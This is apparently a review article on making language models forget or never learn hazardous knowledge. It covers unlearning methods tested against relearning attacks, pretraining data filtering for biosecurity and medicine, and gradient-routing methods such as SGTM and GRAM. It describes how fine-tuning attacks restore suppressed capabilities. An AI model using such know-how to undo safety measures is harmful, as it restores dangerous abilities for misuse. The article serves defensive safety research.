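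In relearning tests, MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, the strongest earlier method, and most of the gain came from the rule about disagreeing gradients. The models had only 14 million to about 1 billion weights. Sondej and colleagues had also removed TAR's first stage to make the comparison cleaner. They note that it would take Deeb and Roger's test to show whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

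Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, did use that test, and they offer a more precise account of why unlearning fails. They calculate the principal components of a model's activations on the forget set, which are directions in the space of activations, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor ones.

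Their simplified mathematical model gives the share of the change along component k that retraining reverses as roughly

1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T),

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose c·σ_k²·T is 3 for a dominant component. Retraining then reverses 95% of the change. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and the same retraining reverses only 3%. Someone could still reverse that change, but would need about a hundred times as many steps to get equally far.

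Xiao and colleagues accordingly take the dominant components out before computing the forget loss, which steers unlearning towards the minor ones. These are the results for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | MMLU | WMDP cybersecurity after unlearning | The same after retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 57.6% (no unlearning) | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
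| Best combination | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination is a large improvement, but most of the gain came from an earlier technique in it, which removes dominant components from the gradients instead of from the loss. With a different forget loss, that technique alone had already lowered the score after retraining from 55.8% to 37.2%. The paper's own addition, when applied to plain RMU, lowered it only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

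The strongest results of 2026 for unlearning in a finished model come from the same idea. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) found that the strongest directions in activations on hazardous biology text represent very general things, such as the words "virus" and "the", while the weaker directions respond to narrow technical content. The 50 strongest directions accounted for 36% of the variation in activations on harmless text in the retain set. Editing the strongest directions therefore harms general ability and removes little that is specific to the forget set. Fine-tuning to restore the knowledge also acts mostly on these directions, so it easily reverses the edit.

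RepSelect computes the gradient for the forget set and finds its 512 strongest directions. It then shrinks each one in proportion to its strength, so that a direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps a tenth of its size. It applies what remains in a single update of the weights, and the whole run takes 5 to 20 minutes. Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five common methods on three models and five forget sets. After relearning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers, relative to the original model, was 4 to 40 times as large as the best rival's.

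Those multiples make it look somewhat better than it is. Every method had to stop once it changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and within that limit NPO and RMU hardly reduced hazardous biology knowledge in the Llama model, so even a large multiple of their effect can still be modest. The absolute figures are more informative. In one test on the Llama model, the probability of recalling the hazardous answers was 0.017 after unlearning and no higher than 0.033 after relearning, which is impressive. The probability of abusive answers about animals rose from 0.128 to 0.178, so the model regained much of a tendency that it had partly lost.

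Sondej and colleagues reply that these probabilities are per token and that small reductions multiply over a whole answer. If each token of an abusive answer is 13% less likely, a 50-token answer is only 0.1% as likely as before. This is correct for one exact wording, but a model can word abuse in many ways, so its chance of giving some abusive answer may fall far less.

The RepSelect paper concludes that unlearning can be robust when applied to a finished model. For factual knowledge, there is now considerable evidence for this, at least in models of up to 16 billion weights and with relearning sets of a few hundred texts. The paper did not compare relearning in these models with learning in a model that had never seen the material, so it is not yet known whether RepSelect removes the knowledge or suppresses it in a way that is much harder to undo.

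### Teaching a fresh model

Lee and colleagues compared a model that had unlearned a language with one that had never learned it. They trained a reference model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the reference model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. No unlearning method that works on outputs could be expected to do better. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the reference model regained the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

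A third model, trained from random weights on the same oracle outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. All three had given nearly the same answers before the fine-tuning, so the difference in speed must come from where their training started. The reference model already had the machinery for processing Korean. Training could match the oracle's poor Korean by cutting that machinery off from the output, which left no error to drive further change. A model with random weights starts without that machinery and builds only what it needs to reproduce the oracle's outputs, which contain no competent Korean.

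This suggests a practical method based on distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies commonly use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models. In practice a developer has no oracle, but can use an unlearned model as the teacher instead. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU. The students relearned the unwanted capability much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The developer has to label less than 0.01% of the pretraining data for the unlearning step, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

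The method works only as well as the teacher suppresses the capability, because the student can learn from any traces left in the teacher's output probabilities. The RMU teacher, which still solved 6.8% of the unwanted arithmetic problems, produced a less robust student than the MaxEnt teacher did. The student can also inherit damage from the teacher. *DUET* (2026) used a model that had undergone heavy gradient ascent as a teacher, and the student had poor general knowledge and still had not properly unlearned the target.

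Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues devised a cheaper variant called UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". It starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. Distillation then repairs the student until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set. Raising α destroys more of the old network, so less of the hidden capability survives, but the repair takes longer and needs more computation. On the Korean task, robustness rose roughly in line with the computation. On the arithmetic task, robustness improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55.

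At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. The saving is modest, and if the model already exists, this computation is in addition to what its original training used. UNDO makes most sense for a company that was going to distil its model anyway.

UNDO did less well in the test on hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied a mild form of it, with α = 0.25, to Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google. Relearning slowed down, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. They suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. This is plausible, but Korean and English are also much easier to separate than hazardous and harmless biology, so more training might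 not close the whole gap.

### Knowledge with two uses

Even with a perfect unlearning method, the developer would still have to decide what to remove. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, think unlearning is best suited to privacy, where the developer can identify the particular records to remove. Dangerous capabilities are harder to specify. A fact is fairly self-contained, but a capability combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, and most of them may be harmless. Even after the developer removes a list of related facts, the model may be able to rebuild the capability from the knowledge it kept.

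Unlearning a broader range of knowledge can also remove useful abilities. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that removing all knowledge of high-school chemistry to prevent misuse would probably go too far. Li and colleagues wrote questions on chemical security for their benchmark but did not try to unlearn the subject, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

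Barez and colleagues add that removal can create blind spots. A model that has lost its knowledge of a type of security vulnerability may miss it when checking code or introduce it when writing code. A model's safeguards can therefore depend on knowledge that the developer wants to remove. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned largely avoided such blind spots, but only because they kept the knowledge.

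Li and colleagues suggest keeping two versions of a model when defenders and attackers need the same knowledge. The public would use the unlearned version, and approved users such as security professionals and virologists could use the original. Like vetted access in general, this works only while the developer keeps the original's weights private.

RepSelect helps reduce overreach by editing narrow directions and leaving general ones intact. A model could then lose specialised facts about dangerous pathogens but keep its ordinary knowledge of virology. However, Barez and colleagues expect a capable model to be able to reconstruct the lost facts from that ordinary knowledge, and a more selective method leaves more of it in place.

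## What happens when a model is never shown the unwanted material?

Lee and colleagues' English-only model learned Korean slowly because it had never developed the internal mechanisms for it. Data filtering aims to produce this kind of model by taking material that teaches an unwanted capability out of the training data before pretraining.

Lee and colleagues knew exactly which of their text was Korean, but a developer who wants a model without knowledge of biological weapons has to find the relevant passages among hundreds of millions of unlabelled web pages. The result therefore depends heavily on the quality of the filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) built a filter at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. O'Brien, Casper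 and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered out text on hazardous biology and published the resulting models, which have 6.9 billion weights. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

### Building a filter

The developer first has to define the domain and collect labelled examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues used the 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues had gathered as the biosecurity forget set for their WMDP benchmark. Chen and colleagues used a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful content. They also tried a method that needs no description, in which they trained a "canary" model on harmful documents and flagged any text it predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

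A large language model can judge documents well, but running it over an entire pretraining corpus would cost too much. The usual solution is to label a sample carefully and train a much smaller classifier on the labels. The classifier scores every document, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold the developer chooses.

O'Brien and colleagues saved more computation by checking for keywords first. They had a 70-billion-weight Llama model extract technical terms from the hazardous papers and kept the 6,178 terms that were most characteristic of them. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, passed without further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest. Building and running the whole pipeline took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

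Rathi and Radford wanted to filter individual tokens, but few labels exist for them. To create some, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 features that responded to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". They trained a classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text in both directions, because the words on either side may determine whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term.

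The last step before pretraining is to replace the text that the filter removed. Otherwise the filtered model might do worse simply because it trained on less text. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool, while O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text until the filtered and unfiltered models had both trained on 550 billion tokens.

### Two kinds of mistake

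A filter can miss hazardous text or remove harmless text. Recall is the share of the hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed documents that really are hazardous. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous. The same classifier might give these results at two thresholds:

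| Threshold | Documents removed | Hazardous ones among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hazardous documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 60,000 | 9,800 | 16% | 98% | 0.28 | 200 |

The higher threshold has a much better F1 score, but it leaves ten times as much hazardous text. The lower one removes about 5% of the harmless documents. That may be acceptable if replacement text is plentiful, but the harmless documents that a filter wrongly removes mostly come from subjects close to the target, such as ordinary virology.

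O'Brien and colleagues chose high recall. Their keyword list, which included terms as general as "bioinformatics", caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set made up mostly of scientific papers, with a precision of 58%. Precision was much lower on ordinary web pages. The Llama model classified only about 11% of roughly 75,000 web documents flagged by the keywords as hazardous, so about nine in ten of those removals were probably unnecessary.

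A good test score does not guarantee a good filter either. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones. On these, Sonnet prompted with the constitution had the best F1 score (0.96), just ahead of a much smaller fine-tuned model (0.94). Filtering pretraining data with the small model alone worked, but filtering with the two combined slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

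### How much knowledge the filters kept out

With their best filter, Chen and colleagues reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they express the reduction as a share of the accuracy above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%.

Expressing the reduction as 33% is sensible, but the filtered model answered only about three fewer questions in a hundred correctly. Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could be several percentage points above or below 33%. The unfiltered model knew little of the material to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that know a great deal. At the cautious threshold used, scores on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics and harmless science did not fall significantly. Stricter thresholds mainly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry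 and biology.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered more aggressively. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more science and more question-and-answer examples. One model had the keyword filter throughout. For another, they added the classifier in the final phase, where it restored some documents that the keywords had wrongly flagged. They set the classifier's threshold at only 0.0105, so it still removed 5% of the documents in that phase.

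| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The two tests of hazardous biology give different estimates of how much knowledge is left. On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The other test presents each of the four answers separately and compares the probabilities the model gives them. On that test, the filtered models scored about the same as chance.

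The most likely explanation is that multiple-choice questions contain clues to the answers. On the full WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues probably remain. Some hazardous knowledge may also have got through the filter, or the models may have inferred it from ordinary biology.

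The filters did little damage to general performance. Scores on four general tests, including MMLU, averaged 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with keyword filtering throughout and 57.9% with the added classifier. The last model's improvement comes almost entirely from one reading test on which scores varied widely between models, so it is probably not a benefit of filtering.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

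Many documents mix wanted and unwanted material. An article about growing vegetables without soil may include a sentence on salmonella, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in their corpus had no medical tokens. In the documents their document classifier marked as medical, only half of the tokens were medical. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still lets many medical passages through.

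They tried two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens, but training ignores its errors in predicting them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. In the sentence "She packed her insulin before the train left", for example, the medical token is "insulin". Under loss masking, the model can still use that word to predict what follows, and may learn something about it that way. Under removal, it reads "She packed her [placeholder] before the train left". This removes the knowledge more thoroughly but leaves gaps in the text.

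Removing tokens produced the 7,000-fold slowdown, while removing whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Yet the document classifier had a higher F1 score than the token classifier (0.94 against 0.89), so F1 scores for different units of text don't reliably predict which filter will work better. When Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds, token filtering also reduced the model's ability in biology less for the same loss of medical ability.

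After further training to answer questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical examinations. The token-filtered models' written answers to health questions were three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and were correct 10 to 20 times less often. One model trained with loss masking attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Scores fell slightly in biology and did not change noticeably in other subjects.

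### Relearning after filtering

The main argument for filtering is that it should be hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens, about 600 times as much text as Roland and colleagues use in their relearning test. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains adapters to push the activations for hazardous text in a direction unrelated to the original one. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected this way. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

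The attack still took little computing power in absolute terms: about 17 hours on two graphics processors, with 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the WMDP benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material would need more expertise. This argument is reasonable for individuals and small groups, but weaker for a government or a well-funded organisation. It also assumes that attackers need data of that quality, which nobody has tested.

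Rathi and Radford compared methods by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. They used RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations in a random direction, as the standard of comparison. These are the results for models with 1.8 billion weights:

| Method | Tokens needed to recover, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
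| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Before fine-tuning, RMU looked the strongest, with a loss on medical text about three times as high as token removal's. Most of that difference disappeared within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. This is consistent with RMU having suppressed the knowledge and filtering having prevented the model from acquiring it.

The weak result for document filtering is harder to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' results. The two studies used different attacks and compared filtering with different methods, but a difference in recall may explain much of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues' keywords caught nearly every hazardous document, whereas Rathi and Radford set their threshold for the best F1 score, and their document filter left many medical passages in the training data. Medicine is also much more common on the web than hazardous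 biology, so their filter had more material to catch.

### Why filtering gets stronger with scale

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown grew with model size. Loss usually falls as a power of the computation C used in training. Suppose the unfiltered model's loss on medical text is

L = a × C^(−α),

and the filtered model's is

L = b × C^(−β),

where a, b, α and β are constants. Rathi and Radford found that filtering makes the exponent smaller, so β is less than α. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the slowdown gives

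slowdown = constant × C^(1 − β/α).

If β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in computation would make the slowdown ten times larger. The filtered model falls further behind as both models grow because it has almost no medicine to learn from. It improves at medical text mainly by learning more English and related sciences, while the unfiltered model can also use its extra capacity to learn more medicine.

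Relearning can become easier even as the slowdown grows. Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover than the smaller ones did, measured as a share of pretraining computation. This share fell for both filtering and RMU, but faster for RMU, which is why filtering's advantage grew. The decline fits Marosi and Antal's finding that general progress makes a withheld skill easier to learn. A developer of a very large model might therefore find that filtering works much better than unlearning but still leaves the capability fairly easy to restore.

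The slowdown also may not keep growing as models get larger. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, so the effect would weaken again at large scale. Neither study's largest model was nearly as capable as the strongest models of 2026. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs once the unfiltered version could answer about half of the WMDP biology questions.

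### Noisy labels

Critics of filtering often object that accurate labels are hard to get and that a model can learn a good deal from the little unwanted material that a classifier misses. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labelling errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. About 11% of the labels already disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's, and flipping one in ten would raise that to about 19%. The slowdown dropped steeply with the first additional errors and then levelled off, so further small improvements to an already good classifier matter a lot.

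A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. This removes nearly all of the unwanted text along with much of the wanted text, but a large enough model can still learn the wanted capabilities from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this brought models closer to the best available combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. It also reduced performance in all areas, so it suits developers who have more computation and text than they need.

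Crude labels also hurt token classifiers less than they hurt document classifiers. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. When they used a weak classifier to label the training data for a stronger one, the stronger token classifier was more accurate than the weak one, but the stronger document classifier was less accurate.

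Claude models, which were far more capable than any model Rathi and Radford were training, helped produce the labels for these experiments. A company training the world's most capable model lacks this advantage because it has no better model to label its data. An older model is probably good enough to recognise a passage about virology, but it may not be able to tell which harmless-looking passages would help a much stronger model develop a dangerous skill.

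### Correcting a mistake

A developer can change a refusal policy in an afternoon, but a filter's mistakes become part of the model during pretraining. If the filter removed too much, the developer can fix this fairly simply by training the finished model on the missing text. Rathi and Radford suggest using the same method to make the separate version for approved users that Li and colleagues proposed.

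If the filter removed too little, the developer has to retrain the model or fall back on unlearning. Starting to filter partway through training is a poor substitute for filtering from the start. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when they delayed it until 40% of the way through training. Adding text later is easier than undoing its effects, so a developer who is unsure about a document has reason to remove it.

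Small trial models can help the developer find some mistakes before the expensive training run. Loss on the unwanted subject can be measured at any size, but tests of actual ability are only useful once a model is large enough to do reasonably well on them. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did so poorly on medical questions, even without filtering, that the tests couldn't show whether filtering had made a difference. A dangerous ability that appears only in very large models might not show up until the final model is trained.

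O'Brien and colleagues tried without success to strengthen filtering by having Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and adding the rewritten papers to the final phase of training. They hoped that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than an ignorant one. The false papers slowed relearning slightly on one test, but they often raised the model's scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the papers made the model familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better.

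Filtering also seems to suit some targets better than others. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text can be easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn from only a small share of documents. It may not work for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, because these need no special knowledge. This would explain the conflicting results. Even when filtering kept precise knowledge out of their models, the models could still use hazardous material that a user supplied in the prompt.

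### What developers say about their own data

Companies disclose much less than these researchers do. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the paper, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025) that the companies could certainly filter data this way but were "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

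Statements from 2026 are still too general to show whether developers deleted only spam or also most material on virology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a filtering pipeline that reduces personal information, among other things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods.

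Anthropic's Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable, the public version, has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Anthropic relaxes in Mythos for vetted users. So the weights must contain any dual-use biology knowledge that vetted users can reach, and the public version suppresses it. As a precaution, Anthropic also treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The protections it lists for this risk are classifiers, access controls, responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights.

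Classifiers and access controls cannot protect a model whose weights are public. In the model card for the open-weight model it released in 2025, quoted by Fortune, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

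## Can a capability be confined to a part of the model that can be switched off?

Filtering the training data produces a single model with fixed capabilities. To make a version for vetted virologists, the developer has to train that model further or pretrain a second one. Any virology text that the filter misses can also affect weights throughout the model. With gradient routing, the developer trains on all the text but uses labels to control which weights the unwanted material can update. If the unwanted capability ends up in a known part of the network, the developer can delete that part from one copy of the model and keep it in another.

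### Choosing where a model learns

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In ordinary training, an error signal travels backwards from the output through every layer, and each weight changes according to the signal that reaches it. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask at chosen neurons. A mask of 1 lets the signal through, while a mask of 0 blocks it, so the weights feeding that neuron don't change in response to it. The mask depends on the label of the text. It applies only to learning, so the whole network still takes part in every prediction.

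They tested this on hazardous biology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. They picked 20 tokens common in virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "influenza", and confined what the first eight layers learned from them to 80 neurons per layer. Deleting those neurons badly damaged the model in general, raising its loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then retrained it on two of the hazardous papers, as an attacker might. Its loss was still 0.182 above the original level on such papers, compared with 0.032 above it on general text.

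Excluding the 20 tokens from the calculation hardly changed the result (0.171 instead of 0.182), so the deleted neurons had held more than those words. However, an attack that uses two papers is very mild, much milder than Roland and colleagues' relearning test.

### Absorption

A developer with labels good enough for gradient routing could instead use them to filter the training data. Cloud and colleagues propose that routing copes better with text the labels miss, because of an effect they call absorption. When a filter misses a virology article, the whole network learns from it. In a routed network, the labelled articles have already trained one region to handle virology, and that region also helps to predict the unlabelled article. The better it predicts the article, the less error is left for the other weights to learn from.

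They saw signs of this in several experiments. In one, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, the channel between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a model with 28 million weights. When they labelled only some of these stories, deleting the region removed more of the model's ability to predict them than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories, but it also made the model perform worse on other stories. When they labelled all of the forest stories, filtering was the hardest to undo by retraining, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after adjusting for the general damage gradient routing had caused.

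DEMix, an older design that sends each text through a separate module for its subject, failed when labels were incomplete. Its forest module never processed the unlabelled forest stories, so the module for everything else learned them. This fits Cloud and colleagues' explanation, in which a region can only absorb material that it helps to predict.

### Selective gradient masking

Blocking the error signal at a neuron has side effects. It distorts the signal that reaches earlier layers, while the weights that carry the neuron's output onwards can still learn from the unwanted text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid both problems with selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They calculate all the gradients as usual and apply the mask only when they change the weights:

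new w = w − η × m × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the training step, and m is 1 if the weight w may learn from the text and 0 if it may not. To remove biology, they reserve a small region of each layer for it and divide the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Parts used for prediction | Parts that may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Biology region only |
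| Confidently labelled as something else | Everything except the biology region | Everything except the biology region |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network | Whole network |

The step in the middle row trains the rest of the network to work without the biology region, so that deleting the region does less harm. The method relies on absorption to confine any biology in the last group to that region.

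Shilov and colleagues first tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled and deleted the Spanish region after training. The model then predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and just 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of what the model could have learned from the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, compared with 100%, by definition, for filtering. Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

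Shilov and colleagues looked for the mechanism by giving a trained model new stories without any masks and measuring the gradients. Spanish stories produced relatively larger gradients in the Spanish region than elsewhere, as absorption predicts. The evidence from the other weights was less clear, because Spanish stories produced gradients there almost as large as English ones did. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

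SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did, unless the classifier found every Spanish story. But the SGTM model also learned English more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the fully trained SGTM model was about as good at English as the filtered model was after 80% of its training.

The second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. The biology region had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. Every article had a single topic label, which meant that biology inside an article on medicine went unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They converted each final loss into a compute penalty, the share of an unfiltered model's training compute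 that a developer could save and still match that loss:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The filtered models did better on general knowledge, partly because they trained on extra general text in place of what the filters removed. The weak filter therefore looks like the better choice for a developer who cares mostly about general performance.

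In a relearning test, the SGTM model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning, or 92 million biology tokens, to match the unfiltered model on biology. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps, the weakly filtered model needed 325, and a model treated with RMU needed only 50. Some of SGTM's resistance could have come from its slightly poorer general ability, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was similar to SGTM's. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model.

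However, the same model was poorly suited to switching biology on for selected users. Even with the biology region in place, its compute penalty on biology was 85%, so vetted biologists would have received a model that had learned little biology. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights reduced this penalty to 30%, but it also made deletion less effective, lowering the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. Developers can therefore choose strict isolation if they only want to remove the capability, but have to accept more leakage if they also want to offer it to some users.

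### One module for each capability

Roland and colleagues designed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), for developers who want both versions. Each feed-forward layer has a large core network and several small modules, one for each specialised capability. All of them receive the same input, and the layer adds up the outputs of those that are switched on:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

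E₁ is the core and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 when its part is on and 0 when it is off, and m₁ is always 1. Suppose the core's output is (0.4, 1.0) and the virology module's is (0.3, −0.2). With the module on, the layer outputs (0.7, 0.8). With it off, the layer outputs (0.4, 1.0), and the model runs as if the module did not exist.

The core trains on every batch of general text. Sometimes one randomly chosen module also switches on and trains, which prepares the core to work with or without a module. Roland and colleagues call the probability of this core robustness. When they set it to 0 in a test on children's stories, the compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 with the modules off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never been trained on general text. At a probability of 1, the core came to depend on a module, and its ratio without one fell to 0.79. Probabilities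 between 0.4 and 0.8 gave a ratio of about 0.93 with or without a module.

For a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it. The core, which for this purpose includes the attention layers and everything else the capabilities share, learns only with a probability called auxiliary spread. The following compute ratios from the stories test show the trade-off between learning a topic well and being able to remove it:

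| Auxiliary spread | Topics switched on | Topics switched off | Switched off, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Roland and colleagues generally used values between 0.3 and 0.5, so the core learns from some of the specialised text. A third setting, a multiplier, controls how often training draws on each specialised dataset. They raised it to 3 or 4 in most of their tests on scientific text.

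### The children's stories

Their main test of the mechanism used two million short stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had a module, and the other 44 formed the core data. Roland and colleagues trained one GRAM model with 26 million weights and compared it with five filtered models, one trained on the core topics alone and four that each had one extra topic. They also tried unlearning with MaxEnt. The average compute ratios were:

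| Method | Core stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics stay well above 0 because the models still have general skill at writing English stories. GRAM's figures are close to those of the filtered models in every column, and it needed one training run instead of five. Switching off a module also changes the stories GRAM writes. One prompt began with a boy called Samuel hearing a strange whirring outside. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien. With the module off, Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields.

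Roland and colleagues then increased the number of topics from 4 to 20, while keeping their combined share of the training text at 20%. Ratios stayed between 0.89 and 0.91 for switched-on topics and at about 0.88 for the core. Removal became less effective as each module received less text. The ratio for switched-off topics rose from about 0.65 with 4 topics to 0.74 with 20, and the ratio after relearning rose from 0.71 to 0.84. With 20 topics, a short period of relearning therefore closed more than half of the gap between switched-off and switched-on topics.

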